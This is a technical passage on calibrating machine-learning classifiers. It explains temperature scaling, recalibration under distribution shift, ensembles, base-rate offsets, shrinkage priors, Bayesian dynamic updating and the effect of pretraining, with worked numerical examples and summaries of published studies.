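Guo and colleagues made this kind of overconfidence widely known in 2017. In one of their examples, reported by Bai and colleagues, a wide network had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. *Deepdefense*, a paper on bacterial immune systems that draws on the same work, links miscalibration to high capacity and little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). However, size alone does not determine calibration, since some later image classifiers are both large and well calibrated.

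*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* tracked the calibration of four networks during training. All four began underconfident and ended overconfident, though two that limited how much information they kept about each image were only slightly overconfident. In another experiment, ordinary networks trained on clothing images with random labels began to memorise the labels after about 40 passes through the data. Nobody can predict a random label for a new image better than chance, yet the training loss still rewards 100% confidence in the training labels.

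A developer can recognise this cause by saving copies of the network at intervals during training and testing each on held-out cases. Accuracy on those cases levels off, while average confidence keeps climbing and the held-out loss begins to rise. By then, accuracy on the training data is at or near 100%. The problem is mostly that the scores are too large, so dividing them all by a single temperature can correct much of the overconfidence on cases like those in training.

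### Confidence before any training

A network may also be overconfident before it has seen any data, when its weights are normally random. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth report in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* that large untrained networks tend to give high probabilities to a few classes and almost none to the rest.

*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) argues that this starting point is an underlying cause of overconfidence. Cheon and Paik propose a warm-up in which the network first trains on random noise with random labels, both drawn afresh at every step. Because the labels have no connection with the noise, the network does best by giving every class the same probability. Its confidence drops to about chance level before training on real data begins.

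Cheon and Paik tested the warm-up on networks of two to six layers, trained on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. Without it, most of the networks were overconfident, and more so with more layers or fewer images, much as the d/n result would suggest. The warm-up reduced calibration error at every combination of depth and sample size, and by the most for deep networks with little data. For ten warmed-up six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, the remaining difference between average confidence and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The warmed-up networks were also more accurate, but this did not explain their better calibration, which persisted when Cheon and Paik compared networks at equal accuracy. The warmed-up networks were also less confident on photographs of house numbers, which were absent from training.

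According to the KAIST press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 under the title "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration". KAIST expects the method to be useful for nearly all deep learning models and links the problem to the false statements of generative AI. The preprint's experiments are too limited to show this. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks were simple, that their networks were small compared with language models, and that they had not tested the method in real applications.

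The experiments show that a different starting point can improve calibration, but not that random starting points cause overconfidence in general. Logistic regression is a counterexample because, unless the data are separable, training reaches the same lowest point of the loss from any start, and the model is still overconfident there. The four networks that began underconfident are also hard to reconcile with the idea that trained networks simply keep their early confidence. More likely, the random start adds to the other causes in small networks with little data.

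This cause is the easiest to check. Before training, the developer runs a few hundred inputs through the network and averages the highest class probability for each input. With ten classes, the average should be close to 10%. If it is much higher, a warm-up on noise takes little effort to try. This applies only to networks trained from scratch, because a pretrained model no longer starts from random weights.

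## How far recalibration holds when the data shift

The quickest remedy for overconfidence is recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing the model, using labelled cases the developer already has. It takes seconds and works well on new cases that resemble the labelled ones. When the data shift, it often still helps, but it can leave much of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and occasionally widens it. How much a developer can correct without new outcomes depends on what has shifted.

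### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before that conversion. For example, if the logits for cat, fox and dog are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. A T above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the classes, while a T below 1 concentrates it on the top class.

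Cat still comes first and dog last, because dividing numbers by the same positive constant never changes their order. The model therefore gives the same answers, including the same mistakes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves the answers unchanged for every input.

The developer chooses T in four steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training.
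2. Run the frozen model on them and save the logits.
3. For each candidate T, compute the log loss, which is the cross-entropy used in training, averaged over these cases.
4. Keep the T with the lowest loss.

For example, a model might be 90% confident in each of its answers to 100 held-out cases with two possible classes, but get only 80 right. At T = 1, the log loss is 0.54. At T = 3, the confidence falls to 68%, below the 80% accuracy, and the loss is again 0.54. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when T = 1.58 and the confidence matches the accuracy. With two classes, 1/T is the calibration slope from the audit, fitted without an intercept, so the slope here is 0.63.

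Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is a convex function of 1/T with a single lowest point, provided the model gets at least one held-out case wrong, so the best T is easy to find. If the model gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by chance in a small sample. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 cases. One safeguard is to forbid any T below 1, though this also prevents correcting a model that really is underconfident.

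### Calibrators with more parameters

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and usually its own offset, so a problem with 100 classes needs up to 200 parameters. Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every other one and needs 10,100. Isotonic regression sorts the held-out cases by stated probability and fits a step function that never decreases, with each step set to the observed frequency of its cases. It can follow any rising curve without assuming a formula, but each step needs enough cases. A step based on 25 cases with a true frequency of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

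Guo and colleagues compared these methods on test data from the same source as the held-out labels. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for one network on each dataset.

| Dataset (classes) | Held-out labels | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Vector | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 5,000 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 5,000 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
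| Birds (200) | 2,897 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 25,000 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 | did not converge |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of method hardly mattered with 500 labels per class, but with 50 per class, matrix scaling overfitted so badly that the result was worse than no calibration. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which suggests that the main fault in these networks was that their logits were too large. In problems with many classes, developers usually fit isotonic regression as a separate step function for each class, which can change which class has the highest probability.

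### Why an old temperature fails after a shift

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. Suppose the inputs in the two-class example change, and answers with a raw confidence of 90% are now right only 65% of the time. The old T of 1.58 still turns 90% into 80%, which is 15 points too high. The right T is now about 3.5, but more labels from the old source would only make the estimate of 1.58 more precise.

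In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under mild distortion, but the ECE rose steeply as the distortion grew. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, nearly every alternative they tried had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, trained a network on three of the four visual styles in the Office-Home image collection and tested it on the fourth. On the familiar styles, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 18.6 to 3.1 points. On the unfamiliar style, it cut the ECE from 36.5 to 15.1 points, which still left the model badly overconfident.

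Temperature scaling raised the ECE on distorted Tiny-ImageNet images from 25.8 to 36.2 points. The network classified only 24% of these images correctly, so underconfidence could have produced an ECE of at most 24 points. The fitted T must therefore have been below 1, which makes predictions more confident. This presumably corrected slight underconfidence on clean images but worsened predictions on the distorted ones, which were already far too confident.

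Temperature scaling did better on three of Zhang and colleagues' real-world shifts. On satellite images from other regions, for example, the ECE fell from 41.9 to 5.7 points. But these datasets also include labelled validation data from outside the training sources. If the temperature was fitted on that data, it would already reflect part of the shift, so the results may overstate how well temperature scaling works with old labels alone.

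### What held up in eight tasks with natural shifts

Artificial distortions are a poor guide to how data change after a model is deployed. The broadest evidence on natural changes comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Four were medical: breast density on mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, eye disease in other countries, and tumour tissue stained at other hospitals. The rest covered camera-trap animals at new locations, drawings in place of photographs, and two tests with subtypes absent from the training data.

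For a single model, the most effective addition to the held-out cases was a small set of pictures unrelated to any of the tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of surface textures. Since no class was right for a texture, they labelled each one with equal probability for every class, then fitted the calibrator as usual. Calibrators fitted with textures had the lowest calibration errors under shift on all eight tasks, for mammograms, which look nothing like the textures, as well as for ordinary photographs.

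The two-class example shows why this works. If ten textures are added to the 100 held-out cases and the network is 90% confident on them too, each texture counts as half right. The log loss is then lowest at a confidence of 85/110, or 77%, and T rises from 1.58 to 1.80. If accuracy later falls to 65%, the model is overconfident by 12 points instead of 15, but if nothing shifts, it is underconfident by 3. With temperature scaling, then, the textures provide a safety margin for every case but no information about which cases have shifted or how far.

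Roschewitz and colleagues saw the same trade-off on several tasks, where the calibrators with the lowest error under shift had noticeably higher error on familiar data. They recommend adding a number of textures equal to about 10% of the held-out cases. However, they chose this share using the same datasets, and the best share differed between them, so 10% is a starting point for a developer with a new task.

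More elaborate calibrators did not do clearly better. Energy-based scaling computes a separate temperature for each case and needs irrelevant images, but ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same images. Another method adjusts the temperature by how far a case lies from the training data. It helped substantially on mammograms, worsened calibration on stained tissue when combined with some calibrators, and made little difference on many of the other tasks.

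Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one, about 95% in this study. Entropy regularisation penalises predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class. Before recalibration, using both gave networks trained from scratch the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and halved ECE on the two unseen-subtype tests compared with the ordinary loss. Either method alone was less consistent. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat the ordinary loss, so the combination is mainly useful where nobody can recalibrate the finished model.

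The findings come only from image classifiers. They also held for networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, which were better calibrated under shift to begin with.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. Suppose three networks are each 90% confident in a two-class problem. If all three predict the same class, the average is 90%. If one predicts the other class, the average for the majority's answer is (90 + 90 + 10)/3, or about 63%. Networks with different random starting weights tend to make similar predictions on familiar cases and to differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the ensemble's confidence falls on unfamiliar cases where a single network's may not.

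In Ovadia and colleagues' image tests, ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE under strong distortion, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of only three networks improved calibration under natural shifts with every calibration method tested.

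Fitting a temperature for each network before averaging gave a lower error on shifted data than fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble. On familiar data, fitting one temperature to the ensemble gave the lower error in five of the eight tasks. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar cases. Fitting a temperature afterwards removes this underconfidence, which would have been useful after a shift.

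Although the irrelevant textures helped single networks a lot, they often made ensembles worse under shift. The textures and the averaging both lower confidence, and together they probably lower it too much. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend applying plain temperature scaling to each network and then averaging the predictions. This takes three to five times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for every prediction.

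### Input shift without new labels

None of these methods uses anything about the new data. Often the developer already has the new inputs and lacks only their outcomes. If the shift is purely an input shift, meaning that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, the old labels are still valid but come in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each old case the weight

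w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

when computing the log loss for T. In practice the developer estimates the ratio, for instance by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

Suppose students make up 100 of a bank's 1,000 old cases but 40% of its current applicants. Each student case gets a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of two thirds. The weighted sample is about as informative as 500 equally weighted cases, which is still plenty. But if only five of the old applicants had been students, each would have a weight of 80, and those five would carry 40% of the total weight. One unexpected default among them could move T substantially. If there had been no students, no weighting could make up for the missing data. Importance weighting therefore needs overlap between old and new inputs as well as an unchanged P(Y | X), and it becomes unstable as the overlap shrinks.

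Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show that calibration can survive under a weaker condition than matching inputs. A model's accuracy at a given confidence is the average of the true probabilities of all the cases that receive that confidence. Under input shift, calibration therefore carries over exactly when this average stays the same at every confidence level:

E_old[P(Y | X) | confidence = s] = E_new[P(Y | X) | confidence = s].

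If students and other applicants with a predicted 80% chance of repaying both repay 80% of the time, the bank can lend to any number of students without harming calibration. If the students repay 70% of the time and the others 82%, every additional student makes the 80% prediction less accurate. The condition also explains why two hospitals' opposite errors, which had cancelled out, begin to show when one hospital sends more patients. But it guarantees only that the shift leaves calibration unchanged. In an example by Dong and colleagues, the model's prediction is 75% where the true probability is 50%, both before and after the shift.

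To make the condition hold, Dong and colleagues add to the network a second output that estimates P(Y | X). They train the network to give old and new inputs the same average estimate at each confidence level. The method needs unlabelled new inputs and changes the model's weights, so it goes further than recalibration. They tested it on three collections of digits, using two as the old data and the third as the new. The table gives the ECE in points for LeNet-5, a small early network. TransCal is a form of importance weighting, and PseudoCal fits a temperature to artificial cases blended to resemble the new data.

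| New data | Uncalibrated | Old temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten) | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS (handwritten) | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

The old temperature and importance weighting barely helped here. The new method did much better, but an ECE of 21.5 points is still far too high to rely on the probabilities, and two larger networks still had errors of 37 and 38 points on the house numbers. One probable weakness is that the second output learns only from old labels, so its estimates of P(Y | X) are also extrapolations where the new inputs look very different. With new labels, the error was at most 1.5 points on all three collections.

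### Base-rate shift without new labels

When only the frequency of the outcomes changes, unlabelled cases are more useful. For example, the earlier flu model was trained when half the patients had flu. If it flagged 80% of the flu patients and 10% of the others on old labelled cases, and it flags 17% of all patients in July, then the new share with flu, q, satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.17, so q = 10%. The developer can estimate the new base rate this way even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

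The developer then divides the odds in every prediction by nine, which turns the stated 90% into 50%, as before, and a stated 30% into about 5%. This last step does require the old probabilities to be calibrated. Temperature scaling could not make the same correction, because both predictions should fall and any temperature that lowers the 90% would raise the 30%.

The calculation assumes that patients with flu and patients without it each look the same as before. Suppose a new cold virus causes the model to flag 15% of patients without flu instead of 10%. It would then flag 21.5% of all patients, and the equation would give a flu rate of 16% when the true rate is still 10%. The method also fails if a new class appears, since the old data contain no cases of it to reweight.

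In *LaSCal*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues use the estimated class frequencies to reweight old labelled cases, estimate the calibration error on the new data, and choose the T that minimises it. Across image and text tasks, LaSCal matched or beat the other methods they tested, including several designed for input shift. It did particularly well on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about half the classes had fewer than 30 old examples. But they created the base-rate shifts by removing cases from some classes, which guaranteed that the cases within each class looked the same as before. The results therefore show that the method works when that assumption holds, and are weaker evidence that it would work in a hospital where patients and diseases change together.

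None of these methods can work under pure concept drift. If a city restricts diesel cars, the cars on sale may look exactly as they did last month, and no calculation on unlabelled data about them can show that buyers' preferences have changed.

### When one temperature is enough

A single correctly chosen temperature can sometimes correct all the miscalibration caused by a data shift. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out when this happens for graph neural networks. These models classify linked items, such as accounts in a payment network, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. The key quantity is h, the share of links that join items of the same class. When h falls, neighbours become a less reliable guide to an item's class, but a frozen model gives them as much weight as before.

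For a linear network with two equally common classes and many neighbours per item, a model that was calibrated on the old graph gives an answer with log-odds t a confidence of σ(t), where σ is the logistic function. Its true accuracy is σ(κt), with

κ = [(2h_new − 1)(1 + 4h_old(1 − h_old)ρ)] / [(2h_old − 1)(1 + 4h_new(1 − h_new)ρ)].

ρ measures how well the features separate the classes relative to their noise. The model is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1, and the best temperature T is 1/κ when κ is positive. With ρ = 1, a fall in h from 0.80 to 0.65 gives κ = 0.43, so predictions made with 90% confidence are correct only 72% of the time, and the best T is 2.3. A rise in h to 0.90 gives κ = 1.61, and predictions made with 90% confidence are then correct 97% of the time. Extra noise in the features, by contrast, can only cause overconfidence. In simulations,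 the predicted temperatures differed from the best ones by 0.11 on average.

One temperature is enough if κ is the same for every item. If the shift affects some items more than others, as with images of familiar and unseen subtypes of animal, no single temperature can fit them all. Separate temperatures could help in principle, but when Bahi added strong noise to a random half of the items, a method that adjusted each item's temperature was only marginally better at picking out errors.

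Bahi also tested five real graphs with added feature noise. A temperature fitted with labels from the new data lowered the ECE to between 0.7 and 2.4 points on all five. The old temperature lowered the ECE on four graphs but raised it from 14.5 to 20.6 points on the fifth. STAC, a label-free method, estimates accuracy on the new data and sets the temperature so that average confidence matches that estimate. On all five graphs, the ECE was higher with STAC than with no recalibration.

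STAC had halved the error in simulations, so the problem was its estimate of accuracy. On a graph of product ratings, it estimated accuracy at 81% when the true figure was 38%, and the ECE rose from 8.5 to 43.2 points. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier work had found that accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence get worse under natural shifts. Checking the outcomes of 200 randomly chosen new cases would have given an estimate within about seven points of the true accuracy, whereas the label-free estimate was off by 43.

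## Using older data and prior knowledge

Recalibration changes only a model's outputs. Developers can also build knowledge from outside a narrow sample into the model itself, by using a known base rate, older cases, or an older model's weights, or by pretraining on millions of other examples. All of these methods make up for scarce data by relying on the assumption that something about the past still holds. When it doesn't, the model's probabilities become less accurate.

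### Known base rates

A developer often knows how common an outcome is from a source other than the training data, such as a disease registry. By Bayes' rule, the correct log-odds for a case x are the sum of two parts:

logit P(Y = 1 | x) = ln[ P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0) ] + logit(π),

where π is the base rate. A pure base-rate shift changes only the second part. Dividing the odds, as in the flu example, therefore amounts to adding an offset to the log-odds:

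offset = logit(π_new) − logit(π_old).

Suppose 10% of the training cases were positive but only 5% are positive where the model is used. The offset is −2.94 − (−2.20), or about −0.75. A prediction of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. Adding the offset gives about −1.6, which is a probability of 0.17.

Developers need the same correction when they deliberately change the base rate in the training data. If 2% of transactions are fraudulent but the developer trains on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate ones, the offset is −3.89, and a predicted fraud probability of 50% becomes 2%.

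The offset is wrong if the base rate fell for another reason. Suppose half of a clinic's patients had an 18% chance of having a disease and the other half had a 2% chance, so the base rate was 10%. If a new specialist centre attracts many of the high-risk patients, the clinic's base rate can fall to 5% without any change in a given patient's risk. This is an input shift, and the old predictions are still correct. The offset would wrongly cut the prediction for the remaining high-risk patients from 18% to about 9%.

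The developer can tell these situations apart without any new outcomes by averaging the uncorrected predictions for the new patients. In this example, the average would be 5% after the input shift, which already matches the known rate, and 9.6% after a pure base-rate shift.

The offset corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall, but not predictions that are too extreme.

### Shrinkage and priors

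Shrinkage counters the inflated weights of a model with too few examples per parameter. It penalises each weight for straying from a target. The developer chooses the weights w that maximise

log-likelihood of the new data − (λ/2) · Σ (w_j − m_j)²,

where m_j is the target for weight j and λ sets the strength of the pull. The target is usually zero, but it can also be the weight from an older model. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a statement of which weights were plausible before the new data arrived. Here the prior is a normal distribution centred on m_j with variance 1/λ.

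For a single weight, the result is roughly an average of the new estimate and the target, each weighted by one over its squared standard error. Suppose a small new dataset gives a weight of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, and an older, larger one gives a target of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.25. The combined estimate is (4 × 1.5 + 16 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.94. For a case whose log-odds are twice this weight, the new data alone gives a probability of 95%, while the combined estimate gives 87%. If the true weight is 1.0, the correct probability is 88%.

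Shrinking a model's weights towards zero makes nearly all its predictions more moderate, so too much shrinkage causes underconfidence. Shrinking them towards an older model's weights lowers confidence only where the new estimates are larger than the old ones, and elsewhere it can raise confidence. If the older model was overfitted, its inflated weights carry its overconfidence into the new model. The developer should check that the older model's calibration slope was close to 1 before using its weights as a target.

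The right amount of shrinkage is also hard to choose. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, repeat an earlier warning that shrinkage can be unreliable in small samples, where developers need it most, because they must estimate the right amount from the same scarce data.

A developer who still has the old cases can use a power prior, which gives each old case a fixed fraction a of the weight of a new one:

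log-likelihood of the new data + a · log-likelihood of the old data.

A weight of a = 0 discards the old data, and a = 1 pools everything. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 old cases were positive, compared with 25 of 500 new ones. Pooling gives an estimated base rate of 9.8%, close to the old rate of 10%. With a = 0.05, the old cases count as 500 and the estimate is 7.5%. The new cases alone give 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. If the rate has halved, even a weight of 0.05 makes the estimate too high, but if it has not changed, the estimate from the new cases alone is too low.

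There is no settled way to choose a. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, note that developers often pool all their data or keep only the recent part, and think neither is likely to be best. Developers can instead pick the discount that would have predicted past data best, but this takes a lot of computation.

### Bayesian dynamic updating

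Bayesian dynamic updating combines old and new information repeatedly. After each period, the model's estimates and their uncertainty, together called the posterior, become the prior for the next period. For the weights β in period u, the prior is

β_u ~ N(β̂_{u−1}, Σ̂_{u−1} / ξ),

where β̂_{u−1} is the previous estimate, Σ̂_{u−1} is its covariance matrix (its uncertainty), and ξ is a forgetting factor of at most 1. A smaller ξ widens the prior, so the new data count for more. The forgetting factor acts like the fraction a in a power prior, applied again at every update. With ξ = 0.9, a period's data keep 90% of their weight after one update and 66% after four. If every period brings equally informative data, the model's memory levels off at 1/(1 − ξ) periods' worth, or ten periods.

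Tanner and colleagues tested the method on survival models, which predict the chance of avoiding an event such as death for a given time. They gave the baseline event rate a vague prior at every update, so the model re-estimated the overall level of risk from the latest data while keeping what it had learned about its weights.

For each scenario, they simulated 600 datasets, fitted an original model to 10,000 people, updated it every quarter and tested it on the following quarter's data. They compared Bayesian updating with leaving the model alone, re-estimating only the baseline, and refitting everything on the latest data. In one version, they followed about 10,000 people continuously, and in the other, only 1,000 new people arrived each month, many with short follow-up.

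When the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year among the 10,000, the frozen model's calibration got steadily worse. All the quarterly updates fixed this about equally well. Only the level of risk had changed, so re-estimating the baseline was enough.

Bayesian updating was more useful when new data were scarce. In a scenario with a rare risk factor and small quarterly datasets, refitting gave calibration slopes of 0.94 and 0.95 in the last two quarters, a sign of mild overconfidence. The other methods gave 0.99.

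The differences were larger when a new treatment arrived and the quarterly datasets were small. With no update, the calibration intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18, so the model predicted roughly two to three times as many events as occurred. Re-estimating the baseline brought the intercept to around −0.3. Refitting and Bayesian updating both brought it within 0.02 of zero, and Bayesian updating ranked people best.

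Refitting usually failed when the treatment also went to people with a particular comorbidity, because too few of them had both the treatment and an event. At the three updates after the treatment arrived, the model could be refitted in only 5%, 25% and 32% of the simulated datasets. Otherwise the old model stayed in use, and the average intercept was between −0.45 and −0.85. With Bayesian updating, the average intercept stayed within 0.04 of zero.

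**In the stable scenario, every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone.** The event rate and all the weights stayed the same, so new data could only add noise to a model already fitted to 10,000 people. In the version with monthly arrivals, a quarter contained only about 25 events, which gives the estimated baseline rate a standard error of about 20%. Carrying over the earlier weights does not prevent this error, because the vague prior on the baseline discards the earlier data on the level of risk.

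Tanner and colleagues also applied the methods to the health records of a million people in the UK, to predict who would catch and die from COVID-19. No method was consistently best. After the first Bayesian update, the model's ability to rank patients was 0.76 on a scale like the AUC's, compared with 0.92 for the original model. The prior caused the drop, because its weights came from a model that made no assumption about how the baseline risk changed over time, while the new model assumed that it was constant. Old weights are safe to reuse in a new model only if they have the same meaning there.

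The baseline was re-estimated on data from August to October 2020, a lull between waves of the pandemic. Over the next three months, there were about 24 times as many deaths as the updated model predicted. The original model did much better. A model that gives too little weight to older data can therefore underestimate risk after a brief lull.

### How much history to keep

Weather forecasting is a good field for studying this trade-off because forecasters learn the outcome of each forecast within days. A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing an ensemble of forecasts. The spread of the ensemble should show how uncertain the forecast is, but the spread is often wrong. Forecasters therefore use past forecasts and observations to fit a regression that corrects the ensemble's average and spread.

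The traditional method fits this regression to a sliding window of recent days. A shorter window follows the seasons more quickly but leaves more chance error. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) reports that 25 days worked best for one such regression, among windows of 15 to 50 days.

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, asked whether data from earlier years would help correct temperature forecasts. They used data from 2010 to 2019 for 15 weather stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. One method used only the latest 40 days. Another added the 81 days centred on the same date in each earlier year, so four earlier years supplied 324 more days. A third used all past data and let the regression coefficients vary smoothly with the season.

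Both methods that used earlier years gave better forecasts than the sliding window on plains, in foothills and in mountains. They usually remained better even after March 2016, when the European weather centre changed the resolution of its ensemble. Lang and colleagues concluded that reducing chance error mattered more than adapting quickly. But at Alpine stations, the benefit nearly vanished when all the training data came from before the change and all the test data from after it.

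In a supplement on rainfall, Lang and colleagues found much the same result. The coefficients from the sliding window fluctuated strongly, with no clear seasonal pattern from year to year, so much of the apparent adaptation was probably noise. They scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score for continuous quantities, which rewards precision as well as calibration, so better calibration may not explain all of the improvement.

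Later work on other forecasts also found some benefit from longer histories. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) trained the same neural network on data from 2010 to 2019 and on data from March 2017 to 2019 only. The longer history gave slightly better results. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) tested methods that search for similar past forecasts. The machine-learning version kept improving as its history grew from one year to eight, despite routine updates to the weather model. A simpler version seemed to level off at four years, though the differences were small.

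The amount of history a model needs also depends on how much it can learn from each day. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) used a rolling window of 365 days for wind speed but 1,816 days for rain, because many days are dry and provide little information about how much it will rain.

Old data can still become stale. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes corrections trained on data up to the end of 2015 and then applied to forecasts from a weather model that had since undergone up to three major updates. Each update makes the old training data less representative. One remedy is to keep the old data but add inputs that describe what has changed. The wind-gust network used extra inputs for the version of the weather model, which seemed to work well. Lang and colleagues' seasonal coefficients do the same for the time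 of year, so that last winter's data can inform this winter's forecasts without distorting those for summer. This remedy works only when the developer knows about a change and has data from before and after it.

### Pretraining as stored experience

A pretrained model's weights reflect older data. Its developers first train it on a huge general collection, then use far fewer examples to adapt it to a task. Two recent studies of image models reached different results on whether this broad early training makes a model's confidence more reliable when the data shift.

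*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, while an older model, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time, with an ECE of 3.8. The newer models' ECE fell as artificial damage to the images got worse. It also fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on a newly collected set of similar photographs, where the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

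Much of this apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling out. When a shift lowers an underconfident model's accuracy more than its confidence, the model moves closer to calibration. Temperature scaling on undamaged images cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points, but it also removed the underconfidence that offsets such shifts. At the two highest levels of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

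Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied models for satellite and aerial images. They used encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was a random baseline. They kept the encoders frozen and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives average results over four datasets at the middle level.

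| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders (%) | ECE, satellite pretraining (points) | ECE, photograph pretraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Cloud | 34 | 40 | 24 |
| Sensor noise | 15 | 69 | 43 |
| Motion blur | 66 | 17 | 7 |

On clean images, the two kinds of pretraining gave almost the same calibration. Under all 15 combinations of damage and severity, the encoders pretrained on satellite images had the higher average ECE and were overconfident. Temperature scaling with 400 clean images made almost no difference under cloud.

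The studies' results differ partly because their models were calibrated differently on clean images. Hekler and colleagues' newer classifiers were underconfident on these images, so a shift had to cancel that underconfidence before they became overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues' classifiers were close to calibrated, so a smaller shift could make them overconfident. Their confidence also came from a newly trained final layer, so any underconfidence in the original classifier was lost. Hekler and colleagues' results on medical images fit this explanation. After they retrained the models on skin photographs, the ECE rose with the error rate again, even for the newer designs.

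Hekler and colleagues attribute the robustness on ImageNet mainly to extensive pretraining on similar data. This probably isn't the full explanation. The older Vision Transformer was pretrained on essentially the same large collection as the newer models, so the way they were trained must matter too. Lehmann and colleagues also found that pretraining on images more like those in the task was associated with worse calibration under shift.

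The kinds of image changes a model learned to ignore may matter more. Damage to an image changed the internal features of the satellite encoders less than those of the others, which may have kept the final layer's confidence high. But one satellite encoder, Panopticon, also had stable features and was the least overconfident of all the encoders tested on this measure. The groups also differed in architecture and size, and developers of photograph encoders often add blur and colour changes during pretraining. Lehmann and colleagues therefore treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They did not test fine-tuned encoders or natural shifts.

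The 16 encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07. A developer choosing a pretrained model should therefore compare candidates on images with the kind of damage expected in use. Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for task data, since calibration was worst when the final layer had the fewest training examples.

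### When old data carry old errors

A common objection to all these methods is that reusing old data keeps the errors in it. How serious this is depends on what those errors are.

An outdated level of risk is the easiest error to correct. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five is calibrated to the middle of that period. If the rate rises from 4% to 8%, the model predicts about 6% on average when it should predict 8%. Temporal recalibration, the remedy they describe, estimates the weights from all the years but the baseline from recent data only.

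An error in a weight takes longer to disappear. Suppose the original data are as informative as four quarters of new data, and the developer uses Bayesian updating with a forgetting factor of 0.9. After four quarterly updates, about 43% of the original error remains. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, only 12% remains, but the model also keeps much less of the correct information from the old data.

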